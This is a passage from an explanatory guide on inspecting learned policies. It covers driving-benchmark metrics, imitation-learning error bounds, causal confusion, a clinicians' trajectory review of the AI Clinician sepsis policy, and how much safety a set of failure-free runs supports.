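The ratio is 0 for an agent that does as well as the reference and 1 for one that does no better than random. For example, if the reference averages −100, a random policy −1,100 and the agent −157, the ratio is 57/1,000, or 0.057. A negative ratio means the agent beat the reference. This can happen because the reference agent's planning is imperfect, and a learned reward sometimes guides the planner better than the true reward does.

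In the Follow task, the jet has to turn onto another aircraft's flight path and stay on it. Over ten repeats, the median regret ratio was 0.120 with the better kind of tree and 0.000 with a neural network. Bewley and colleagues then plotted 500 trajectories from the best repeat of each model, where the ratios were 0.057 for the tree and −0.010 for the network. They could barely tell the two sets of paths apart, so someone with only the plots would have missed the difference in reward.

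In the Chase task, the jet has to pursue an erratically moving aircraft while staying above a safe altitude. With the tree, eight of the 500 plotted runs (1.6%) broke the altitude limit, although the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The regret ratio for the same repeat was −0.011, so on average this agent slightly outscored the reference. The score alone would not have revealed the breaches. An inspector would also want to count the reference agent's breaches to know whether the learned reward caused them.

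Bewley and colleagues give another reason to look at plots. If real pilots supplied the preferences, nobody would know the true reward, so researchers could not compute most of the scores. Even in this study, the standard depended partly on visual inspection, because the researchers spent several hours adjusting the reward functions until the resulting flights looked reasonable.

### Open-loop and closed-loop comparison

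In an **open-loop comparison**, the inspector takes states that the expert visited and checks what the policy would do in each, without carrying out those actions. In a **closed-loop comparison**, the policy acts, and its actions affect which states it reaches next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of a popular driving test, points out that real driving is closed-loop, because every scene depends on what the driver did before, including any mistakes. Researchers mostly run closed-loop tests in simulation because real crashes are dangerous.

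An open-loop test compares the agent's actions with the expert's in situations the expert recorded, so the agent's mistakes never affect which situation comes next. An agent might make only one mistake in a hundred decisions on this test and still be unable to act on its own, because one mistake can lead to a situation the test never covered.

A standard result in **imitation learning**, in which a program learns to copy an expert, puts a limit on the damage. Suppose a copy has a probability ε of disagreeing with the expert at each step along the expert's path. A run lasts T steps, and a bad step costs at most 1. If an instructor undid every mistake, the expected cost would be at most εT. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 1. Without the instructor, the argument goes as follows:

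1. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, which is at most ε.
2. After that mistake, the copy may be somewhere the expert never went, so its error rate on the expert's path no longer tells us anything. In the worst case, it loses 1 at that step and at every later one, for a total of T − t + 1.
3. Adding this up over all the steps at which the first mistake could happen gives at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2, which is no more than εT².

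With the same numbers, εT² is 100, a loose upper limit that would mean losing every step of the run. If we keep the exact probabilities from step 1, we expect to lose about 37 steps, still far more than 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) outlines this argument and also proves that, without further assumptions, no learning method can avoid the T² growth in every environment.

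In many environments, unlike in the worst case, an agent can recover from its mistakes. A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane can steer back if it has learned how, but ordinary expert recordings may contain few examples of this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a training method that supplies such examples. The learner acts, the expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on those labels too. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. It can help only when the agent can still recover.

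Inspectors can use the same idea to test a policy by starting the agent slightly off the expert's path, or nudging it during a run, and checking whether it recovers.

### How well open-loop scores predict driving

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues tested how closely open-loop scores are related to closed-loop driving performance. They trained 45 models to steer a simulated car, then measured each model's steering error on expert recordings and the share of trips it completed when driving. Among the half of the models with the lowest steering error, the absolute correlation between the two measures was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

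The prediction improved when the test went beyond the expert's usual view. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when they included cameras facing 30 degrees to either side, which show roughly the view from a car pointing the wrong way. This fits the argument about compounding errors, since a policy has to act well after the car has left the expert's path.

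Codevilla and colleagues also compared two models with similar average steering errors. One crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. In the recordings, the first model made one large, brief error during a turn. Such an error barely changes an average taken over hours of mostly straight road.

Open-loop scores predicted driving performance no better in later tests on harder routes. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 model variants on 36 simulated routes, using a driving score that combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. Two measures that had correlated at about 0.65 with completed trips in 2018 correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score.

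Their own measure gives more weight to errors in situations where the model is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the model several times on the same input with random parts of the network switched off, and checked how much its answers varied. With this measure, the correlation rose to 0.69. The improvement is useful, but the researchers also tuned how the measure combines different errors, so it needs further testing on new kinds of model. In longer outdoor trials with a small remote-controlled car, plain action error predicted the driving score better than the new measure did.

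Which general approach performs best can also depend on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) used nuPlan, a driving simulator and collection of 1,300 hours of real vehicle movements. In closed-loop tests, a planner using hand-written rules more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, also found that learned planners did very well in open-loop tests but struggled in closed-loop ones. It cautions that the rule-based planner may have had an unfair advantage because the other cars in the simulator followed similar rules. Closed-loop results therefore depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

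### Driving benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks have tried to fix these problems in both kinds of test. NAVSIM improves the open-loop test by having the model plan the next four seconds of driving from a real recording, then checking whether that plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. A collision that is the car's fault can reduce the score to zero, however close the plan is to the human driver's path.

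Bench2Drive tests driving models on 220 short simulated routes, each built around a difficult situation. According to *Comfortably Stuck*, it is now the default closed-loop benchmark for models that drive directly from sensor data.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gathered published results in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* to see whether NAVSIM scores predict performance on Bench2Drive. Across seven models, the older measure, distance from the expert's path, had no significant correlation with the driving score, and the model closest to the expert had the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models, where 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order.

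This is good evidence that checking a plan for collisions and progress works better than measuring its distance from an expert's path. But the comparison covers only eight models, which differ in their sensors and training data as well as in how they plan. Some also ranked differently on the two tests. SafeDrive had the best results on all three of NAVSIM's safety measures and came third overall on NAVSIM, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, which is doubtful because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports slow driving separately.

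Another limitation of NAVSIM is that the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the model's car does, which no scoring formula can change. If the car cuts in sharply, the driver behind won't brake or swerve, so the manoeuvre may look safer than it would be on a road.

Even a closed-loop score measures more than safety. On Bench2Drive, hitting a pedestrian halves the score for a route, so a car that hits one person and finishes without other infractions still gets 50 out of 100. An inspector assessing safety should check the number of collisions. The benchmark also scores comfort, using limits that researchers fitted to expert driving recorded ten times a second. *Comfortably Stuck* questions whether such a check still measures the same thing when researchers move it into a closed-loop test. For instance, a car stuck behind an obstacle can meet the comfort limits because it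 isn't moving.

*DriveE2E* (2025), another closed-loop benchmark, partly defends open-loop testing. Of the five models it tested, AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error and also drove worst. However, UniAD drove best, although VAD's paths were closest to the expert's. The paper suggests that open-loop scores are more informative when the recorded driving is difficult and varied, since almost any model can predict what an expert does on an empty, straight road.

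The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores only as supporting evidence because they cannot measure accumulating errors or recovery. A second survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react. It adds that open-loop measures often penalise good alternatives, such as safely passing a parked van on the side the expert did not choose.

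### Matching the expert for the wrong reason

**Causal confusion** happens when a policy trained to copy an expert bases its actions on something that correlates with the expert's reasons but isn't one of them. If an expert waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives off, a recording at ten decisions per second contains 299 decisions to stay still and one to go. A policy that has learned "if the car is stationary, stay stationary" agrees with the expert on 299 of the 300, or 99.7%. In a closed-loop test, it stops at its first red light and never moves again.

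Wang and colleagues cite a simple network that matched the best open-loop results on the nuScenes benchmark, a widely used collection of driving recordings. Its only inputs were the car's own speed and acceleration, which are a good guide to where an expert will be a few seconds later. But the network had no information about the road or other traffic, so it could not respond to a pedestrian.

The fast-jet study found a milder case. In the Chase task, the true reward depends on four features, including the distance to the other aircraft, which is ideally 20. The learned tree used all four, but also used features that the true reward does not include, such as how quickly the two aircraft were closing. None of its rules used a distance below 43.3, so it had not learned the ideal distance. The agent still outscored the reference, and Bewley and colleagues suggest that the extra features may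 have helped it. Its good paths gave no reason to suspect that the learned reward was partly wrong, which the researchers discovered by reading the tree.

Inspectors can test for causal confusion by changing the suspected cause while keeping everything else the same. For the stationary car, they could turn the light green and see whether it moves. They could also show it a red light while it is moving, since a copy that relies on its own speed may drive through.

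### When the expert is unsafe

All these comparisons treat the expert's behaviour as correct. If the expert is unsafe, close agreement is not evidence that the agent is safe, and may be a reason for concern.

Zhou and Li give a small example of how badly this can go. An agent crosses a grid of 64 cells, some of them unsafe, to reach a goal. At each step, it has a 20% chance of moving at random instead of following its decision. The expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, yet the agent learned from 10,000 expert demonstrations that all reached the goal and avoided the unsafe cells. A random sample of that size would contain about 2,460 failures, so these demonstrations cannot be representative of the expert's behavior.

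The learning method, apprenticeship learning, estimates the reward the expert was pursuing and trains a policy to match the features of the states the expert visited. From the clean demonstrations, it learned that the goal was valuable but not that the unsafe cells were bad, and the resulting policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one. An inspector who watched all 10,000 demonstrations would have seen no sign that the expert was unsafe, or that the learned policy would be more than three times as likely as the expert to enter an unsafe cell.

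Zhou and Li solve this by stating the safety requirement separately. After each round of learning, a program called a model checker calculates the policy's probability of entering an unsafe cell. If the probability is above the limit, the program produces a set of likely paths that lead to failure. The learner then searches for a policy that stays close to the expert's demonstrations and far from those paths. The method found a policy with a 19.0% chance of failure when the limit was 20%, and one with a 4.2% chance when the limit was 5%.

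Both policies are safer than the expert, so they must sometimes behave differently from it. An inspector who graded them only on agreement with the expert would penalize the differences that make them safer.

Making a policy safer can also make it worse at its task. Zhou and Li tested their method on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. They counted a run as unsafe if the pole leaned too far while the cart was too far from the centre.

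| Policy | Chance of an unsafe run | Average steps with the pole up |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 |

In cart-pole, the safest policy lets the pole fall, so a departure from the expert is not good just because it reduces risk. Somebody has to decide how much performance to give up for safety. The cart-pole probabilities come from a model that the researchers built from sampled data, so they are only as reliable as that model.

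A policy learned from a safe expert isn't necessarily safe either. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded people steering simulated robots by keyboard. For each of four tasks, they collected 40 demonstrations with a safety cost of zero, meaning no violations. They trained policies on these demonstrations using several learning methods, and every method produced violations on every task.

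In one navigation task, an agent trained without regard for safety had an average cost of 49.15. Pure imitation reduced this only to 44.80, and its results varied widely between repeats. The researchers' own method, SafeQIL, uses a discriminator to estimate whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations, and steers the agent back towards familiar states. It reduced the cost to 34.22, but earned less than half the human demonstrators' reward.

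An inspector who finds a disagreement should therefore find out what each choice leads to before deciding whether the agent or the expert was wrong. In a simulator, they can run both choices from the point where the paths separate, much as the DISAGREEMENTS algorithm does for two agents. If trying the agent's choice could injure someone, as when the expert is a clinician treating patients, people usually have to judge the disagreement from the records.

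## A worked review: clinicians inspect a sepsis treatment policy

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. They often disagree about how much of each to give, and when. Low blood pressure can deprive the organs of blood, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs.

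Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy called the AI Clinician to choose these doses. Its estimated value, based on the records of past patients, was higher than that of the doctors' own decisions. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the policy from the published code and examined what it would do. The three steps of their procedure, **trajectory inspection**, are to select surprising cases, read simulated paths beside the medical record, and test each suspicion on the whole dataset.

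### How the researchers built the policy

The replication used 20,090 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. It followed the original method:

1. Divide each patient's record into four-hour blocks and keep at most 20, from about 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to 52 hours after it.
2. Sort the blocks into 750 groups with similar measurements, such as age, blood pressure and white blood cell count. Each group is a state.
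3. Sort the treatment in each block into one of 25 actions. Fluids have five levels (none, or one of four dose ranges), and so do vasopressors.
4. End every record with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.
5. For each state and action, count how often patients moved to each other state. Leave out any action that doctors took fewer than five times in that state.
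6. Treat these frequencies as a simulator of patients, and calculate the policy that earns the most reward in it.

The simulator can also produce rollouts. It starts from a real patient's state, draws an action from the policy, draws the next state from the recorded frequencies, and repeats the two draws until the stay ends or reaches 20 steps.

### Estimating value from other people's decisions

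Because letting an untested policy treat patients would be unethical, researchers use **off-policy evaluation**, which estimates a policy's value from records of other people's decisions. The AI Clinician's main result came from weighted importance sampling, which gives a patient's outcome more weight if the policy would probably have made the same decisions as the doctors.

If π is the new policy and μ is the doctors' policy, patient i receives the weight

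wᵢ = ∏ₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

This is the probability of the patient's path under the new policy divided by its probability under the doctors' policy. The environment's probabilities are the same in both, so they cancel. The estimated value is the weighted average of the outcomes Gᵢ:

V = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The method works only if the recorded state contains everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the patient's outcome. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the data. Doctors give drugs to 50 of them, of whom 20 die, and no drugs to the other 50, of whom 5 die. The doctors' policy has a value of 50, because 75% of all the patients survive and 25% die. A policy of never giving drugs is scored only on the 50 untreated patients, so its value is 80, because 90% of them survive and 10% die. But if doctors gave drugs to the sicker patients for reasons missing from the data,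 withholding drugs from everyone could kill many more people.

Long records also make the estimate depend on very few patients. If a policy always gives the same action in a given state, and each action has an 80% chance of matching the doctors' choice independently of the others, it will match every decision in a 20-decision record for only about 1% of patients.

The way researchers choose a policy can also inflate its score. According to *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021), the AI Clinician's developers repeated the training 500 times with different splits of the data and kept the policy that did best on the test set. The highest of 500 noisy estimates is likely to be high partly by luck. They also tested the policy on a second collection of hospital records, which guards against luck but not against a bias that both collections share.

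### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The original results included a policy that never gives drugs. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 repeats. They argued that the evaluation was at fault, because patients who died despite good care counted against the doctors but had almost no effect on the new policy's score if it would have treated them differently.

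In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-drug policy scored well because the method had evaluated it only on the healthiest patients. They said the AI Clinician had no such advantage, because it recommended higher vasopressor doses than the doctors gave.

That reply only partly answers the criticism. A policy that recommends plenty of drugs could still get its score from the healthier patients within each state, if the doctors knew something about them that was missing from the data.

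Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version of the policy and plotted its recommendations for one patient. For much of a 15-hour period, the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended target, yet the policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues rejected this as "proof-by-example". The plotted policy came from a different model, which was trained on only 5,366 patients and used one-hour blocks. The patient was also unusual, since the doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little change in treatment.

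The reply is right that one path, chosen by a critic and produced by a different policy, is weak evidence of how the AI Clinician usually behaves. Komorowski and colleagues added that their system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for clinical use.

Most of these objections do not apply to Ji and colleagues' review, because they used the published code, chose patients by stated rules and checked their findings against the full dataset.

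### Step one: select surprising cases

The reviewers looked for surprisingly aggressive treatment by listing the 15 states in which doctors had taken the policy's recommended action at most 1% of the time. They compared the recommended action with the doctors' most common one in the ten states where the recommended action was rarest, then chose a state where the two differed greatly.

Patients in this state had mostly normal measurements, apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. Doctors most often gave no vasopressor and 30 cc of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip line open. The policy recommended 848 cc and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Of the 632 times this state appeared in the training data, doctors chose their most common action 161 times and the policy's action 6 times.

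To find **surprisingly positive outcomes**, the reviewers ran five rollouts for each real patient in the test set, starting from the patient's first state. They averaged the difference between simulated and actual rewards for each starting state, then looked at states where the simulated rewards were much higher. From one of these states, they picked a patient who had died although he survived in all five rollouts.

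Both rules compare the policy or simulator with what doctors did or what happened to patients. They can therefore reveal mistakes that HIGHLIGHTS would miss because the agent's own Q-values are wrong.

But selecting cases with the largest gap between prediction and outcome will also pick out patients who were likely to survive but died. In the original data, 22.5% of patients died. If a simulator correctly assigned a patient that risk, all five rollouts would end in survival about 28% of the time, and some of those patients would die in reality. The reviewers needed the medical record to judge whether the prediction was unreasonable.

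### Step two: read the paths beside the medical record

**Patient 1** was recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Doctors had given her fluids and vasopressors soon after the operation, but had greatly reduced or stopped both by the time the rollouts began, 20 hours into her stay. Scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and doctors later gave her diuretics to remove excess fluid. She went home in good condition five days after surgery.

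The policy would have restarted both treatments at larger doses. The reviewers thought this would probably have increased the risk of fluid overload, and they found no clear reason to support her blood pressure.

The simulated paths were odd in other ways too. Two of the five ended within four hours of a vasopressor dose, and in most of the five the patient left intensive care while still on the drug. Doctors would normally wean a patient off vasopressors and watch her before letting her leave. The drug should also raise blood pressure within about half an hour, but the simulated pressure barely changed at the next step. In one rollout, the patient received a particularly high dose between 32 and 36 hours, but her blood pressure did not rise until between 40 and 44 hours.

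**Patient 2** arrived after collapsing, with a large amount of fluid around his right lung. Doctors drained it and gave him antibiotics and vasopressors. Scans showed a large tumour, which turned out to be stage IIIA lung cancer. Twelve days after the end of the recorded trajectory, he moved to comfort care and died soon afterwards.

For a patient with cancer, the policy recommended limited fluids and vasopressors. Every rollout predicted that he would be alive 90 days later, and two predicted that his stay would end within four hours. The reviewers judged that adjusting these two treatments was very unlikely to save him, because neither treated the cancer.

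Without the medical notes, this case might have looked like evidence that the policy could save a patient who had died under doctors' care. The notes also raise a question about the reward, which counted only survival even though that was no longer the only aim of his care. The researchers had tried to exclude patients in comfort care, but their rule missed him because it applied only to patients who died within 24 hours of the end of the recorded data.

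Ji and colleagues write that these anecdotes do not prove "that something is fundamentally amiss with the model". One of the four authors is a physician, and they report no second, independent reading of the cases. They therefore turned each oddity into a question they could answer by counting.

### Step three: test each suspicion on all the data

The reviewers first checked whether the learned policy was making simulated stays end so early. They ran the simulator with the doctors' policy instead and compared the lengths of the simulated stays with those in the training data. Both the simulator and the doctors' policy came from these data, so the lengths should have matched, but short stays were much more common in the simulator.

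This happened partly because the researchers cut the records off at step 20. If a patient was still in intensive care at that point, the data showed the stay ending, followed by survival or death. The simulator uses only the current state and action, not the number of steps so far, so it could not learn that these endings happened only at step 20.

Suppose, for example, that 100 patients remain in the same state, on the same treatment, for all 20 steps of their hospital stays. The data contain 2,000 visits to this state and 100 endings, so the simulator learns that a stay has a 5% chance of ending at each step. About 62% of simulated stays will end before step 20, although none of the real ones did.

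Ji and colleagues point out that comparing average lengths of stay can miss a difference in how the lengths are distributed. In the example, if the simulated stays have no time limit, a few very long ones bring their average back to 20 steps, the same as in the data. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues defended their simulator by comparing averages, which were 14.51 steps in the simulation and 14.42 in the real records.

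The policy recommended such high doses because the simulator did not account for sample size. In Patient 1's state, all six patients who received the recommended treatment had survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the common treatment, so the recommended treatment looked better.

That difference could easily be chance. If the rare treatment had the same 92% survival rate as the common one, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time. The six may also have differed from the others in ways not recorded in the data. The rule that removed actions with fewer than five examples did not exclude the rare treatment, because it had six examples.

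The problem affected many other states. The reviewers examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely taken the policy's recommended action. On average, doctors had taken that action about 6 times per state, compared with about 155 times for their most common action. In 99 of these states, the doctors' most common action included no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87, often at a high dose. These states accounted for 26.2% of all steps in the training data.

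In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, Komorowski and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician avoids rare decisions. Their evidence was that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation. In the other 237 states, 5% or less matched, so this evidence offers little reassurance about patients in those states.

Among rollouts that ended with the simulated patient surviving and being discharged, 52.8% ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the training data.

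The four-hour blocks may explain part of the gap. Each block records the highest vasopressor dose given, so a patient who received the drug only in the first half hour of the final block and was then stable still appears to have been discharged on vasopressors. Cutting records at 20 steps may also have contributed, since 10.3% of the survivors whose records were cut short were on the drug at that point. That share is well below 52.8%, so these features of the data do not account for the whole gap.

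### Faults of the simulator and faults of the policy

A strange rollout can come from a bad decision, a bad prediction of what follows, or both, and an inspector who sees only the path may get the cause wrong.

| What the reviewers saw | Likely source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stays that end too soon | Simulator | They also occur under the doctors' policy |
| Blood pressure that responds too late | Simulator | The drug normally acts within half an hour |
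| High doses for a stable patient | Policy, trained on too few examples | The recommendation is visible without running the simulator |
| Discharge on vasopressors | Possibly both | The policy gives more of the drug, and the simulator ends stays too early |

The reviewers could separate the causes in the last row by running the doctors' policy in the simulator, as they did for the length of stay, and counting the patients discharged while on vasopressors. If the share remained high without the new policy, the simulator would be at fault.

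A hospital would use only the policy's recommendations, so an error in a simulated blood pressure could injure a patient only by changing what the policy recommends. This can happen because the researchers calculated the policy inside this simulator. If simulated patients often leave within hours, a treatment whose harm takes a day to appear will look safer than it is.

The policy's headline score came from real patients' records rather than these rollouts, so the policy could score well even if the simulator made poor predictions. Inspecting the trajectories revealed faults that the score had not, and counts across the dataset showed that these faults affected more than two patients. The review does not show how the original AI Clinician would affect survival, because Ji and colleagues studied a replication and did not treat anyone. They also did not repair the policy and test it again,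 so their explanations for the high doses and the discharges on vasopressors are less certain than their explanation for the early endings.

### Reviews and trials in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still judge most learned medical policies on old records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of policies learned from fixed healthcare datasets. Of these, 45 relied entirely on historical data, and only three had tested their policies in a prospective trial with people.

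Their own experiment suggests that the AI Clinician's four-hour blocks deserve more suspicion. They trained policies to control insulin in 30 virtual patients with diabetes, using data that either kept its original timings or was grouped into blocks. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician that had produced the data. Evaluating the policies on grouped data hid this problem, because the estimated returns were 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved. The study used insulin rather than sepsis treatment and did not test methods like the AI Clinician's, which learn a simulator first, so the size of the effect may differ for the AI Clinician.

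Some evaluators now compare several estimates of a policy's value. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses two methods that fail in different ways. One can give extreme weight to a few patients, and the other can predict poorly for treatments with little data. The study treats agreement between them as more informative than either estimate alone. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) warns that agreement does not justify ignoring assumptions the methods share. For example, if the records leave out how ill a patient looked to the doctor, both estimates may be wrong.

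Auditors can also change a patient's measurements and see whether the policy responds sensibly. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes such audits, based on international treatment guidelines, because standard scores do not show whether a policy follows clinical principles. For example, an auditor could lower only the blood pressure and check whether the policy recommends a higher vasopressor dose. This method needs no simulator or decision tree distilled from the policy, but it can test only principles that doctors already agree on.

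*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how 38 intensive-care physicians responded to AI recommendations in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a member of the research team as the nurse. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe recommendations, they either said they would stop them or asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

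These results are encouraging for obvious errors. But the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and defined unsafe ones as extreme doses. Physicians might not do as well with a dose that is only moderately wrong, or with a policy that makes the same small mistake across many patients.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a system that recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among similar past patients. Although it is not a reinforcement learning policy, the researchers evaluated it on 6,928 patients using weighted importance sampling, and overall it scored significantly better than the patients' doctors. It did significantly less well relative to the doctors among patients with many abnormal measurements and those whose plausible treatments differed widely,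 and in both groups its estimated value was below the doctors', though not significantly.

The researchers then gave 228 physicians descriptions of difficult cases for which five experts had already rated the treatments. The system's single recommendation was a best-rated treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose a best-rated treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it often adjusted it to a similar but better treatment. Reviewing only the system's paths would therefore have given a misleading picture of the decisions physicians made with its help.

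The AI Clinician's developers have also moved towards bedside testing. The trial registration for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes an earlier safety study in which off-duty doctors reviewed the system's output on batches of patient data. The new study would run the system in real time in four intensive-care units to test whether this is feasible before a large randomised trial. In early 2026, the registry still listed the study as not yet enrolling.

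The study excludes patients admitted for planned surgery, because they routinely receive antibiotics as a precaution and do not have sepsis. In the 2018 dataset, antibiotic prescriptions counted as one sign of infection. Patient 1 was recovering from heart surgery, and the extracts from her notes that Ji and colleagues print mention no infection, so she may not have belonged in a sepsis dataset.

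## How much safety a set of clean runs supports

Ji and colleagues found faults in the sepsis policy by looking for surprising cases, but inspectors often watch hundreds of runs and see nothing wrong. They can use a clean record to calculate a limit on how often the policy is likely to fail, but they can't conclude that it never fails. A policy that fails once in 1,000 runs, for example, has a 61% chance of completing 500 without a failure.

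### From no failures to an upper bound

Suppose every run has the same probability p of failing. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The **95% upper bound** is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 500 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%. A policy that fails more often than that would produce 500 clean runs less than one time in 20.

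Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Someone who has watched a dozen clean runs cannot rule out that the policy fails one time in five. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or 208 days at ten minutes each.

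Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact formula and use it to plan trials. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

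The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this policy fails less than 0.6% of the time. That probability would also depend on what the inspector knew beforehand. The 0.6% bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be far lower or even zero.

When some runs fail, the inspector can calculate a range for the true failure rate. The fast-jet agent broke its altitude limit in eight of 500 runs, or 1.6%, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 3.1%. If the true rate were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing eight or more failures, and if it were at the upper end, a 2.5% chance of seeing eight or fewer.

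### What the bound takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 500 runs were 50 runs in each of ten office layouts, and the layout alone determines whether the can-collecting robot fails. The inspector then has only ten independent tests, and the upper bound is 26%.

The policy must stay the same. If engineers retrain it after run 400, the first 400 runs are evidence about a different policy. More training does not always make an agent safer. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured the failure rates of 50 versions of a simulated humanoid, saved at different points in its training, and found that later versions sometimes failed more often than earlier ones.

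The test distribution must match the conditions of use. Suppose the robot fails in 4% of its shifts on wet floors and never on dry ones. If 1% of the test shifts have wet floors, its failure rate in testing is 0.04%, and it has an 82% chance of completing 500 shifts without a failure. In a building where 20% of shifts have wet floors, it will fail in 0.8% of all shifts, which is above the 0.6% bound.

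An inspector can check for this by calculating a separate bound for each important condition. If only 20 of the 500 clean runs took place at night, the upper bound for night runs is 14%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, describes using the rule of three in the same way for patients of a particular age or sex.

Finally, the **viewer must recognise every failure**. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when researchers report no side effects, reviewers ask how thoroughly they looked. If a viewer misses half of all failures, the chance of seeing one in any run is p/2. The equation becomes (1 − p/2)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, and the upper bound doubles to about 1.2%. If the viewer catches only one failure in ten, it rises to about 6%. Inspectors can estimate how many failures a viewer misses by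 mixing recordings of known failures into the set. This will not help with failures that nobody knows how to recognise, such as the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

Picking the best of many policies weakens the evidence, as it did with the AI Clinician. If a company tests 20 policies that each fail in 0.6% of runs, about one will complete 500 runs without failing. The company should test the chosen policy again on new runs.

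### Using weaker agents to find failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare but very harmful. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million clean miles to show that its car crashes less than once per 100 million miles.

Their solution is to spend the test runs on situations that are likely to cause trouble. A program can learn to predict these situations from past failures, but a well-trained agent provides few examples. The researchers therefore used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often. The method works as follows:

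1. During training, record the starting conditions of each run, how far training had progressed, how much randomness the agent was using, and whether it failed.
2. Discard the earliest runs, in which the agent failed very often.
3. Train a neural network on the remaining records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the version of the agent.
4. Draw a large number of possible starting conditions at random, and choose the one with the highest predicted risk for the finished agent.
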